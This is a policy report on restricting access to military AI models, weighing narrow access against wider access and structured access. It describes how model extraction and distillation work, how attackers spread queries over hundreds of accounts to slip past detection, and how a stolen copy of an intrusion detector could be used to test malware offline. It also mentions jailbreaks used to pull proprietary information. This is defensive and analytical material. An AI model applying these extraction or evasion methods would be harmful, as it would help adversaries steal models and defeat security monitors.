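# Restricting access to military and other critical AI models to prevent theft and reverse-engineering

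## Defence models and the routes by which an adversary can reach them

Restrictions on access to military AI limit who may query a model, inspect it or hold a copy of it. They are meant to stop an adversary from stealing the model or learning how to defeat it. Armed forces and security agencies use AI to find vehicles in drone footage, guide weapons in the last moments of flight, sift intelligence and search software for flaws. A defence model is an AI model that such a body relies on in operation, whether it runs inside a drone or in a classified data centre. The restrictions also keep out people with good reasons for access, including auditors and allied forces. An auditor is anyone outside the developing team who checks a model, such as a government tester, a legislature's investigators or an independent firm. Allied forces might want to use the model or need to judge how far to trust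 it.

### What a model consists of

A reconnaissance drone may carry an image recogniser, a small model that marks military vehicles in the video from the drone's camera. The input is one frame of video, stored as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. The output is a set of labels with scores, such as "tank, 0.91" for one patch of the frame and "truck, 0.64" for another. The model computes the output from the input through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the learned numbers in those calculations are the weights. A recogniser small enough for a drone may have a few million weights. The largest language models, which take in and produce text, have hundreds of billions or more.

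A model can be written as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output, θ is the weights, and f is the design, meaning which calculations run and in what order. Many designs are public. The weights are usually the expensive part, and anyone who has both the weights and the design can run the model on their own machines and alter it freely.

Training sets a model's weights. Engineers start with random numbers, run the model on an image labelled with the right answer, measure the error, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over a large collection of images until the errors stop shrinking. Pictures of enemy equipment under netting or half sunk in mud are hard to get, so armed forces treat them as an asset. According to UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks*, Ukraine's defence ministry opened 5 million battlefield images for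 training Ukrainian defence AI in August 2026, and British companies will be able to train models for unmanned systems on real battlefield data. After training, the drone needs to carry the weights but not the images, and a small recogniser's weights fit in a file that takes seconds to copy.

Engineers can also train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), a method called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models to get smaller, cheaper ones. Model extraction is the reconstruction of a model, or of a close imitation, from its answers to queries, and distillation without the owner's permission is a form of it. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sends a set of queries Q = {q₁, …, q_K} to a target model T and uses them to train a substitute S that resembles T. One measure of resemblance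 is fidelity, the share of inputs on which S and T give the same answer, including T's mistakes. If the drone's recogniser takes a milk tanker for a fuel truck, a perfectly faithful substitute does too, and an enemy looking for ways to fool the drone may care more about that shared mistake than about the substitute's accuracy.

Reverse-engineering is a broader term for working out how a system is built or how it behaves by examining its outputs, software or hardware, whether or not this produces a working model. A copy may be an exact stolen duplicate or an extracted imitation that only approximates the original.

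### Where the models run

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and a model on board selects the exact aim point, for instance a propane tank, as it approaches. The computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars. The drone had a camera but no antenna, so nobody could query the model by radio, and its owner could not send it a command to erase itself. Every sortie carried the hardware into enemy territory, and some of the AI-equipped drones failed to explode and came down largely intact. Ukraine had already seen similar equipment in the V2U, another Russian drone that searches for targets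 by itself. Its computer was built on the same Nvidia module, according to a military intelligence report relayed by Hubina (2025) in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*.

Large language models, by contrast, mostly run on closed networks, which have no connection to the public internet. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 release from the US War Department (formerly the Department of Defense), lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that agreed to run their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 handles information classified up to secret and Level 7 handles still more restricted material. The department's much larger chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.7 million users by the end of August, but MeriTalk's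 *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that the assistants added that month are cleared only for controlled unclassified information.

The best-documented case is at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, was running on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers at Los Alamos and its sister laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, share the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages. There the model runs on the government's own computer, whereas under the contract described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. OpenAI also keeps control of the safety software around them, puts its own security-cleared staff alongside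 the users, and does not install the models on edge devices, which are computers in the field such as the one in a drone.

The suppliers can also change quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work once run on models from the US company Anthropic had moved to other vendors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake. Using several suppliers reduces that dependence, but each new one adds premises and staff through which a defence model might leak.

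Some commercial models with strong hacking ability are also restricted to approved defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was concerned the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. By late May Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced access for about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet set requirements. A criminal who obtains a hacking model can use it against anybody, whereas an enemy who reads the drone's recogniser learns how to hide from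 that drone.

### Four routes to a model

An adversary can query a model, capture the hardware that runs it, steal the weights from a network or through an insider, or piece together published documents about it.

Copying a model by querying it requires a way to feed in inputs, a way to see the outputs, and enough computing power to train a substitute. *Model Extraction*, from the US research institute RAND, describes the commercial case, in which an attacker can collect thousands of pairs of inputs and outputs from a service that sets no limit on queries, then train an imitation at a fraction of the original's cost. RAND rates the difficulty as low to moderate where safeguards are missing, and higher for models with complex outputs, such as those that control a machine. That rating does not apply well to the reconnaissance drone, which offers the enemy no interface. Supplying inputs is easy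 enough, since anyone can place a decoy under the flight path. But the recogniser's answer appears on the operator's screen, and the enemy has to guess it from whether the drone circles back or artillery opens fire. A drone like the Molniya reveals more, because observers on the ground can sometimes see what it aims at.

To collect many answers from the model, the enemy would need a login to the ground station, a drone from an export customer, or a captured drone running on a bench. It could then use those answers to build an imitation of the model. Schwarzer and colleagues, several of whom work for the defence company Thales, argue that a working replica of a military model lets an adversary prepare evasion offline, where the owner cannot notice. Evasion means giving a finished model an input that misleads it. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, distinguishes it from poisoning,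 in which the attacker corrupts the data before or during training. Wang and Luan (2026) note in their survey of attacks, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, that an extracted copy can also help an attacker recover some of the training data. For the drone, that might mean traces of the images used to train its recogniser.

To extract a model from captured hardware, an adversary needs a reasonably intact unit, a laboratory and time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators in Ukraine found no encryption on the Molniya's module, so they could view its stored terrain images and read in its code which classes of object the model had been trained to attack. A module that runs a recogniser must normally store the weights as well, though neither Tom's Hardware nor Meduza mentions whether the investigators copied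 them. An enemy could expect to get the same kinds of material from an unprotected reconnaissance drone: the list of vehicles it recognises (and, by omission, those it does not), images of the ground it was meant to fly over, and the weights. The list alone is useful, because some countermeasures do not require the weights, such as the plastic sheeting now propped at odd angles around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia to throw off image recognition. Anti-tamper measures are design features that prevent, delay or detect such examination. Even where they keep the storage closed, the enemy may still be able to query the model by switching the unit on and showing it pictures.

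What an adversary learns from captured equipment loses value as the owner changes that equipment. Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* describes specialists who take recovered weapons apart, map their internal systems, trace the components to their makers and reconstruct what each part does. They estimate that Ukraine usually needs four to six months to develop a working countermeasure, and that Russian engineers can change the weapon again within two or three. Those figures cover drones in general, including their navigation sensors. A model may become outdated faster or slower than a circuit board, depending on how often its owner retrains it.

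Theft requires access to the owner's or supplier's network, or an insider who already has it, and gives the thief the original model. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes unreleased weights and training data as high-value targets for states that lag behind in computing power, and cites warnings from FBI officials that China and others are actively targeting US AI firms. A closed network removes the easiest way in, but the weights still have to be moved onto it. A press report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3. The escort reflects the value of the weights, and the briefcases show how little space a leading model takes up. The drone's recogniser is far smaller and probably exists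 in more places, such as the contractor's training servers, the system that distributes updates, and a maintenance laptop near the front. A thief with access to any of these could obtain the current model for the whole fleet without having to recover a downed drone, and the owner, who still has the file, might never notice. Someone inside the contractor might also take the training images and the next version.

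An adversary can learn about defence models by patiently reading published documents. In *The Business of Military AI* (2026), Amos Toh and Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, used procurement data, other public records and interviews to describe Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software to pick out people and objects in satellite and drone footage. They reported which kinds of data Maven now draws on, from phone locations to radar and infrared sensors, and what the Pentagon plans to spend on Maven's main system, but they could not see the military's AI inventories, which are secret. Records that are harmless individually can also reveal sensitive information when combined. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* relates a hypothetical from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, in which an AI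 system combines maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment data to assess which units are least ready to fight, although no single document contained that assessment. Lee was referring to an organisation's own protected data, but an outsider can attempt the same with public records.

In the drone's case, a tender might give the camera's resolution and the vehicles that the recogniser must identify, and an engineer's conference paper might name the recogniser's design. An enemy could use these details to train a stand-in on its own pictures. The stand-in would have different weights, and the enemy could not tell how closely it matched the original without having the original to compare. It would still make other routes easier, because the enemy could use it to decide which queries to try first and which chip to look for in the wreckage.

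### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Security researchers sort access into rungs. Black-box access means being able to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing more. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers the weights and all the internal calculations. For the drone's recogniser, the rungs look like this:

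| Access | What the holder sees | What an inspector can do with it | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The label for any image submitted | Count the mistakes on a set of test images | Collect answers with which to train an imitation |
| Grey-box | The label and the scores behind it | Find near misses, such as an ambulance that almost counted as a missile launcher | Learn more from each query and pick out the images closest to a wrong label |
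| White-box | The weights and every step of the calculation | Trace which parts of an image produced a label | Keep the model, and compute which changes to a vehicle's paint would hide it |

Almost everything an inspector can do with white-box access is also useful to an enemy. Someone who holds an image recogniser's weights can calculate how much changing any one point in a picture would raise or lower the score for "tank". An inspector uses this calculation to find out whether the recogniser responds to the tank or to the snow around it, while an enemy can use it to design camouflage. An inspection differs from an enemy's access in whether the work happens in the owner's building, how long it lasts, who watches, and whether anything leaves the room.

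Allies may also need greater access to a model. An allied army can fly a drone with black-box access to its recogniser, but it needs the recogniser's scores to set its own threshold for raising an alarm. It needs the weights to retrain the recogniser for its own terrain or to keep it working after the supplier stops supporting it. Once the ally holds the weights, an adversary can steal them from the ally as well as from the supplier.

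Model extraction lets an attacker with black-box or grey-box access to a model gain unauthorised white-box access to an imitation of it. A rule that limits outsiders to the lowest level of access therefore protects the weights only as well as it prevents a faithful imitation.

The military does not always have the fullest access to the models it uses. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check and monitor the proprietary systems it buys. Under OpenAI's cloud agreement, the Pentagon sends requests and receives answers, while the company runs and updates the safety software that screens them.

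## The case for keeping access narrow

Security services have long shared secrets only with people whose work requires them. Applied to defence models, the same rule would let a drone's operators see what its recogniser detects and a few engineers hold its weights, and it would turn down most other requests. Supporters of the rule reason roughly as follows:

1. Every outside user of a defence model might leak it, whether on purpose, through carelessness or because someone has taken over their account.
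2. Nobody can recall a leaked model.
3. An enemy with a copy can rehearse attacks on it unseen.
4. The owner should therefore give access only to people whose work requires it, and only as much as the work requires.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of users, even if all of them are loyal. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model in any year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of n users leaks it within t years is then 1 − 0.999^(n × t). Over one year, that is about 1% for ten users, nearly 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. In practice, the risk varies between users. An inspector in a guarded room poses less risk than a contractor with the weights on a laptop, so who has access can matter more than how many people do.

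The risk also grows the longer users keep their access. A hundred users with access for ten years also have a 63% chance of at least one leak, and one leak is enough to give an enemy a copy of the model. An agency cannot delete that copy from an enemy's server the way it can change a stolen password. If it learns of the theft, it can retrain the model so that the copy goes out of date.

An enemy could also use the offline rehearsal that Schwarzer and colleagues warn of to defeat an intrusion detector, a model that monitors a military network for signs of attack. With a copy of the detector, the enemy could test thousands of variants of its malware offline, then use only a variant that the copy had classified as harmless. The defenders could not learn from the failed attempts because those would never reach their network.

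The same researchers, from Thales Germany and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treat this as a problem for NATO's readiness to use AI. Allied forces increasingly share networks and software services, so one model may answer requests from many machines in several armies. Most defences against extraction come from civilian services and look for one suspicious account at a time, whereas NATO has to expect a well-funded attacker who spreads queries over many accounts and hides them in ordinary traffic. In the researchers' experiment, 400 accounts were enough to get past a well-known detector. They think this mismatch undermines NATO's ambition to test and verify AI across the alliance. They propose better detection, which would track what all the queries together reveal about the model, and do not ask for fewer users. A supporter of narrow access therefore also has to argue that such detection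 is not ready and that limiting the number of accounts is the best protection until it is.

Some supporters of narrow access would apply it to allies as well. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters in April 2026 that the United States would be "very, very careful" about sharing AI technology with its partners, according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026).

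### The White House memo on adversarial distillation

Nakasone was answering a question about Chinese copying of American models. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo on the subject, NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, the most capable ones available. The memo, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*, describes copiers evading detection with tens of thousands of proxy accounts and exposing proprietary information with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

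Besides lost sales, Kratsios worried that the copiers can deliberately strip out security protocols, according to a passage quoted in Eadicicco (2026), *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*. For example, a company may train its model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, and whoever trains the copy can leave the refusals out. Representative Bill Huizenga, the sponsor of a House bill to identify and punish the copiers, argued in The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that the United States must keep China from stealing American models because their cyber capabilities are now so strong.

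According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memo commits the government to telling AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, making it easier for companies to coordinate their defences, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these commitments limits who may use a model. In June the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies against "malicious distillation attacks" and other threats. The agencies may help companies vet their staff, secure their data centres and run joint exercises in which experts attack their models.

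Kratsios also weakened the case for narrow access by conceding in the memo that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can appear comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. An adversary that relied on those benchmarks might find its copy disappointing in use.

The memo named no company, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted American companies, and the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese laboratory. In July, Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling the Anthropic model to build its own Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

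### Elbaum's proposal for a military head start

Restricting who may use the Pentagon's own copy of a model does not protect the version sold to the public. Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, bases a proposal on this point in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026). He observes that the military's most advanced systems depend on commercial frontier models. These systems include Project Maven and Lattice, the software that the arms company Anduril uses to link sensors to weapons. A closed network stops an adversary from querying the military's copy of a model, but the adversary can subscribe to the public version and distil it to get a similar capability. If it finishes before the military has built the model into its own systems, the military loses its advantage before using it.

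Elbaum suspects that this is already happening. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 15%, yet the gap between their best models on one leaderboard, Arena, shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Elbaum thinks distillation very likely explains a significant part of the catching up, because it saves the computing power that China lacks, but grants that its exact share is hard to measure. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, gives distillation less weight. R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek well known in January 2025, was efficient mainly because of a change in its training method, and Fedasiuk expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

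Elbaum wants the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to place liaisons inside the leading AI companies, where they would learn what a model can do months before its release. When a liaison saw an advance in capability that mattered for operations, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive use. The National Security Council would issue a "strategic overmatch" designation to give the company legal cover for delaying the public release, and the Pentagon office would acquire the model and build it into military systems. The company would receive an "overmatch premium", paid through defence investment channels, to compensate for lost revenue.

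Elbaum's plan has partial precedents. Elbaum cites a recent executive order that set up a voluntary framework for federal access to some frontier models up to 30 days before release. This appears to be the order on AI security that *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates to 2 June. Elbaum also cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its hacking model to selected defenders first. Companies usually hold a model back because they think it is dangerous, but under Elbaum's plan the government could ask for a delay because a model was militarily valuable, even if it posed no new danger to the public.

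Elbaum accepts that a company delayed by a few months could lose its market position and its best staff, especially if its rivals faced no such constraint. The premium is meant to make up for this, but Elbaum does not specify an amount, and money for lost sales would not necessarily bring back customers who had settled on a competitor.

Elbaum regards the exclusive period as only a reprieve, during which the Pentagon should train the model further on new data from the theatre of operations and integrate it into its working systems. Automated checks would stop an update from making the model worse at something the previous version did well. The resulting model could stay on closed networks, so an adversary that had copied the public version would still lack whatever the military had added.

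### A timing example

One objection is that an adversary can send hundreds of thousands of queries within days of a model's release. Elbaum replies that companies release a new frontier model every four to six months, so by the time an adversary has copied and deployed one, the United States will already be launching the next.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on how fast the military works. Let E be the months of exclusive use before public release, D the months from public release until the adversary has a working copy, and I the months the military needs to put a model into service after receiving it. The military's lead with that model is then

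lead = E + D − I.

This example assumes a release cycle of five months, the middle of Elbaum's range, with E at 3 and D at 4. The values of E and D are illustrative, as are those of I in the table. The military receives model A on 1 January, the company releases it to the public on 1 April, and the adversary finishes its copy on 1 August. Model B reaches each stage five months later. For simplicity, the example also assumes that the copy is as good as the original, that the adversary can use it at once, and that the military can work on two or more models at the same time.

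| Months to put a model into service (I) | Model A enters service | Lead over the copy | Position during each five-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 March | 5 months | One model ahead throughout |
| 4 | 1 May | 3 months | One model ahead for three months, level for two |
| 7 | 1 August | None | Level throughout |
| 10 | 1 November | Minus 3 months | One model behind for three months, level for two |

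The last row shows where Elbaum's reply falls short. On 1 August, when the adversary finishes copying model A, the company is a month from releasing model B. The Pentagon has had model B for two months, but its troops are still waiting for model A. A shorter or longer release cycle would not change how many months the military is ahead. If integration took four months, the military would be ahead for three months out of every four on the fastest cycle in Elbaum's range, and three out of every six on the slowest.

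The copying delay could be much shorter than four months. Kratsios accused Moonshot on 22 July, about six weeks after Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June. If copying took six weeks, a military that needed four months for integration would have a lead of about two weeks. The delay could also be longer, since another article in Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones at about seven months since 2023. That would give the same military a lead of six months. Neither figure measures copying alone, because the accusation does not establish how much of Kimi K3 came from Fable, and the seven-month average includes everything else that Chinese laboratories did to catch up.

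At present E may well be negative. In its June memorandum the White House ordered the defence and intelligence agencies to speed up procurement to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. If the military received a model two months after the public did and took four months to integrate it, while an adversary took four months from the public release to copy it, the military would be two months behind. Cutting a month from integration would help as much as a month of exclusive use, without any payment to the companies. But integration includes testing, and Elbaum warns that the Pentagon's testing already cannot keep up with the pace of updates. Liaisons could help even without an exclusive period, because officials who knew what was coming could plan the tests before the model arrived.

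### What the view has to show

Narrow access is worth its drawbacks only if an adversary could copy the model with the access they can get. Any subscriber can query a commercial language model, so we can learn little from studies of such models about a drone with no interface the enemy can use.

A copy must also stay useful for long enough to matter, and how good it has to be depends on its purpose. An adversary that wants a frontier model's abilities needs a copy that performs nearly as well as the original, and here Kratsios's concession counts against the case for narrow access. For rehearsing an attack on an intrusion detector, it matters more that the copy behaves like the original.

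Finally, the controls have to keep out adversaries as well as honest users. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distilling commercial models would be unenforceable, because anyone who can read a model's outputs, including a paying customer, can turn them into training data. Defence models have fewer users, and their owners can check each user, so controls on them are more likely to work. Elbaum's proposal would keep customers away from a new model for a few months, but the weights would still be on the company's servers, where a thief could steal them before the public release.

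## The case for wider access

Some supporters of wider access expect an enemy to obtain a model sooner or later, and want armed forces to build systems that stay safe afterwards. The expectation that secrets leak comes from cryptography, where it is more than a century old. Other supporters think an owner can keep a model from enemies while letting inspectors and allies work with it under supervision.

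### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Armies had begun to send orders by telegraph, and the enemy could capture the codebooks that kept those orders secret. The second rule, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

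A cipher combines a message m with a key k to produce scrambled text, c = E(k, m). An enemy who captures a cipher machine learns the method E but still has to find k. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to try. If a key leaks, the army issues a new one, and the enemy cannot use the captured machine to read the next day's messages.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, grant that hiding the workings of a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it gives the owner a false sense of security. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies the point to AI, arguing that secrecy makes attacks take more effort but that an attacker who adapts can get round it.

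The principle does not apply neatly to AI models. In a model y = f(x; θ), the design f is often public, so the weights θ seem the closest equivalent to a key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets two conditions for any secret a defence relies on: the owner must be able to replace it easily, and an adversary who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Weights meet neither condition well, because every answer reveals something about how they behave, and replacing them means retraining the model, testing it and sending it to every drone.

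Unlike a new cipher key, which is unrelated to the old one, a recogniser retrained on mostly the same images will probably make many of the same mistakes. If an enemy used a stolen copy to find 50 paint patterns that hide a tank, and 30 of them still worked after retraining, the theft would have kept most of its value. To do better, the owner would need new training images or a different design, which take longer to get.

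Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, tried to give a classifier a cryptographic key. They assume an attacker who knows the design and training data and sees every output, but cannot access a secret block inside the system. The owner of a hosted model can keep that block on its own premises, but a drone has to carry it into enemy territory. If the classifier was trained to work with one key, changing the key also means retraining the classifier.

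A more basic difficulty is that models depend more on secrecy than ciphers do. Cryptographers can publish their methods because good ciphers withstand attackers who know them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues reported that few defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, had withstood attackers who adapted to them. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, still described significant limits to the known defences. A model's owner therefore loses more protection by giving up secrecy than a cryptographer does.

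The principle makes better sense for the whole system around the model. NCSC advises designers to plan for the model to fail by adding fixed rules outside it, or by combining several models with different designs or training data. On the reconnaissance drone, this could mean adding a heat sensor beside the camera and having an analyst compare the two. An enemy with a copy of the recogniser might still fool it, but fooling it would not be enough to hide a tank.

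### Encryption exports in the 1990s

The United States once tried to stop strong encryption from spreading. It put encryption on its Munitions List in 1954, and in the early 1990s the rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, to register as an arms dealer before publishing his encryption software online. By then PGP, an encryption program Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, was circulating on the internet.

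The controls also weakened security at home. The software company Netscape made a US edition of its web browser with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a single modern computer can try them all in days. The US edition was hard enough to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the weaker international edition. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the Munitions List, and by 2000 the government had greatly simplified the rules for exporting it.

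CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* asks whether limits on AI models resemble the abandoned bans on exporting encryption or the controls on nuclear weapons. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) compares that year's dispute over Anthropic's models to the encryption fight. The precedent is weaker for defence models, because the United States never lifted the State Department's controls on encryption designed for military use.

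Defenders of AI controls usually point out that a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, whereas Zimmermann could not recall PGP from the people who had downloaded it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026 after a US export order. But a company cannot switch off stolen weights or a rival's model. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place the model within one generation of the American frontier.

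The other difference is that PGP ran on a home computer, while the largest AI models need racks of specialised chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that US chip controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies, but notes that developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, which Reuters describes as smaller than the leading models and designed for a PC with one graphics card. The drone's recogniser already runs on a module that costs a few hundred dollars, so the cost of hardware does not protect it. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies of a large language model a hostile state could run at once, but the state could probably run some.

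Encryption also mostly protects its user, whereas a hacking model can be used against anyone. For this reason, a Lawfare article concedes that export controls on a model as capable as Mythos could be justifiable. But it regards the chip controls as a warning, because China's gap with the United States narrowed while they were in force. A Just Security article on American and Chinese technology allows that controls may at least gain time, and Elbaum, who proposes a military head start, seeks no more than that.

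### Open weights for defence

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended this practice in a 2024 letter quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*. He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", so keeping models closed would handicap allies and small companies without stopping China.

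Zuckerberg added that most technology companies do little to make such theft harder, which is as much a reason to improve their security as to publish their models. RAND researchers consider weights easier to protect than design know-how, because an owner can keep weights in one place, while know-how is spread across code, documents and people. Zuckerberg, whose company competes with sellers of closed models, has since become more selective, saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly (Fortune, 2025).

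Several retired American officers argue for wider access. James Marks, a retired major general and former head of the Army Intelligence Center, thinks advanced capabilities are unlikely to stay within one company or country. Marks (2026), in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, also worries about depending on closed models, because the seller can change them or cut off access overnight. Robert Dees, also a retired major general, is mainly concerned with control. Dees (2026), in *A retired general's warning*, objects that the Pentagon rents its AI from companies that can veto how it is used, and wants models that the United States and its closest allies can run and audit themselves.

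The most practical case, made by CSIS, is about maintenance. A model may need retraining as conditions change, which requires access to the weights. The US Army faced a similar problem in a helicopter replacement programme worth nearly $70 billion. It turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for open, modular design, and chose a company that supplied all the technical data needed for maintenance. With open weights, several contractors could compete to maintain the same military AI system. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and recommends that the Pentagon collect data on costs and use.

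Most of these benefits come from the military having the weights, which would not require making them public. Dees's own proposal includes models built specially for defence and shared among allies, which need not be public. CSIS responds that the makers of closed models are unlikely to hand over weights for other contractors to modify. Publishing a model avoids that problem, but a large enough customer might also avoid it by paying more. Publication also allows more people to work on the model. Patrick McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, expects start-ups and universities to build military tools on open models without paying billions to train their own. But McSpadden (2026) would still keep closed models for some missions, including those involving advanced weapons or highly sensitive intelligence sources.

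An adversary can download the same models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used Meta's Llama for military purposes. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* recounts that Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for a bill that could have effectively banned American companies from releasing open weights. The article opposes such restrictions.

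NCSC identifies a danger more directly relevant to the officers' plan, that an enemy can use a public model to design attacks on a military model adapted from it. Engineers often adapt a general model to a special task with a little extra training, and the adapted model keeps many of the original's properties. An enemy can therefore adapt its own version of the public model, design attacks on that, and expect some of them to work on the military one, so it has less need to steal the military model.

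### Faults that secrecy hides from the owner

Secrecy can also keep an owner from discovering flaws in its own model. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a hostile expert may find it first. Companies and public bodies once released datasets, including Netflix viewing histories, believing that removing names had made the data anonymous. Critics had doubts early on, but practice changed only after outside researchers showed that they could identify people in the data.

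Ordinary testing misses rare faults. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000). An enemy would search for inputs that cause failures, so the owner needs testers who do the same. Developers are often poor at this. Most published defences against adversarial examples came with flawed tests, as other researchers soon showed. Those defences protected laboratory models, but a drone's recogniser is the same kind of model, and if its design and tests are secret, few people outside the project can correct them.

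A Brookings commentary cites this as a reason to publish weights, since only company insiders can examine the inner workings of a closed model. But publishing weights does not guarantee that anyone will examine them. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open software is safer only if people study the code and its developers fix bugs promptly. They also argue that disclosing exactly what a model measures can make it less useful, a problem they think has no good parallel in computer security. For example, if a network's intrusion detector scores traffic partly on how much data leaves at night, an intruder who learns this can send the data during the day.

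### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) named an arrangement between publishing a model and hiding it. Under structured access, people use a model through an interface that its owner controls, without receiving the weights. Shevlane was mainly concerned with the misuse of commercial AI. He observed that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, and that an owner can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

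Withholding selected information does not achieve the same result. When Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT, they left out the code that produced text because they worried about offensive replies. Users either could not run the chatbot or found a substitute for the missing code and could then use the chatbot however they liked.

Shevlane divides the owner's controls into two kinds. The first, use controls, determines who may use the model and for what, through measures such as vetting, monitoring and query limits. The second, modification and reproduction controls, stops users from altering the model or building their own version to escape those rules. Both work best when the model stays on the owner's computers, where the owner can also tighten the rules later or close an account.

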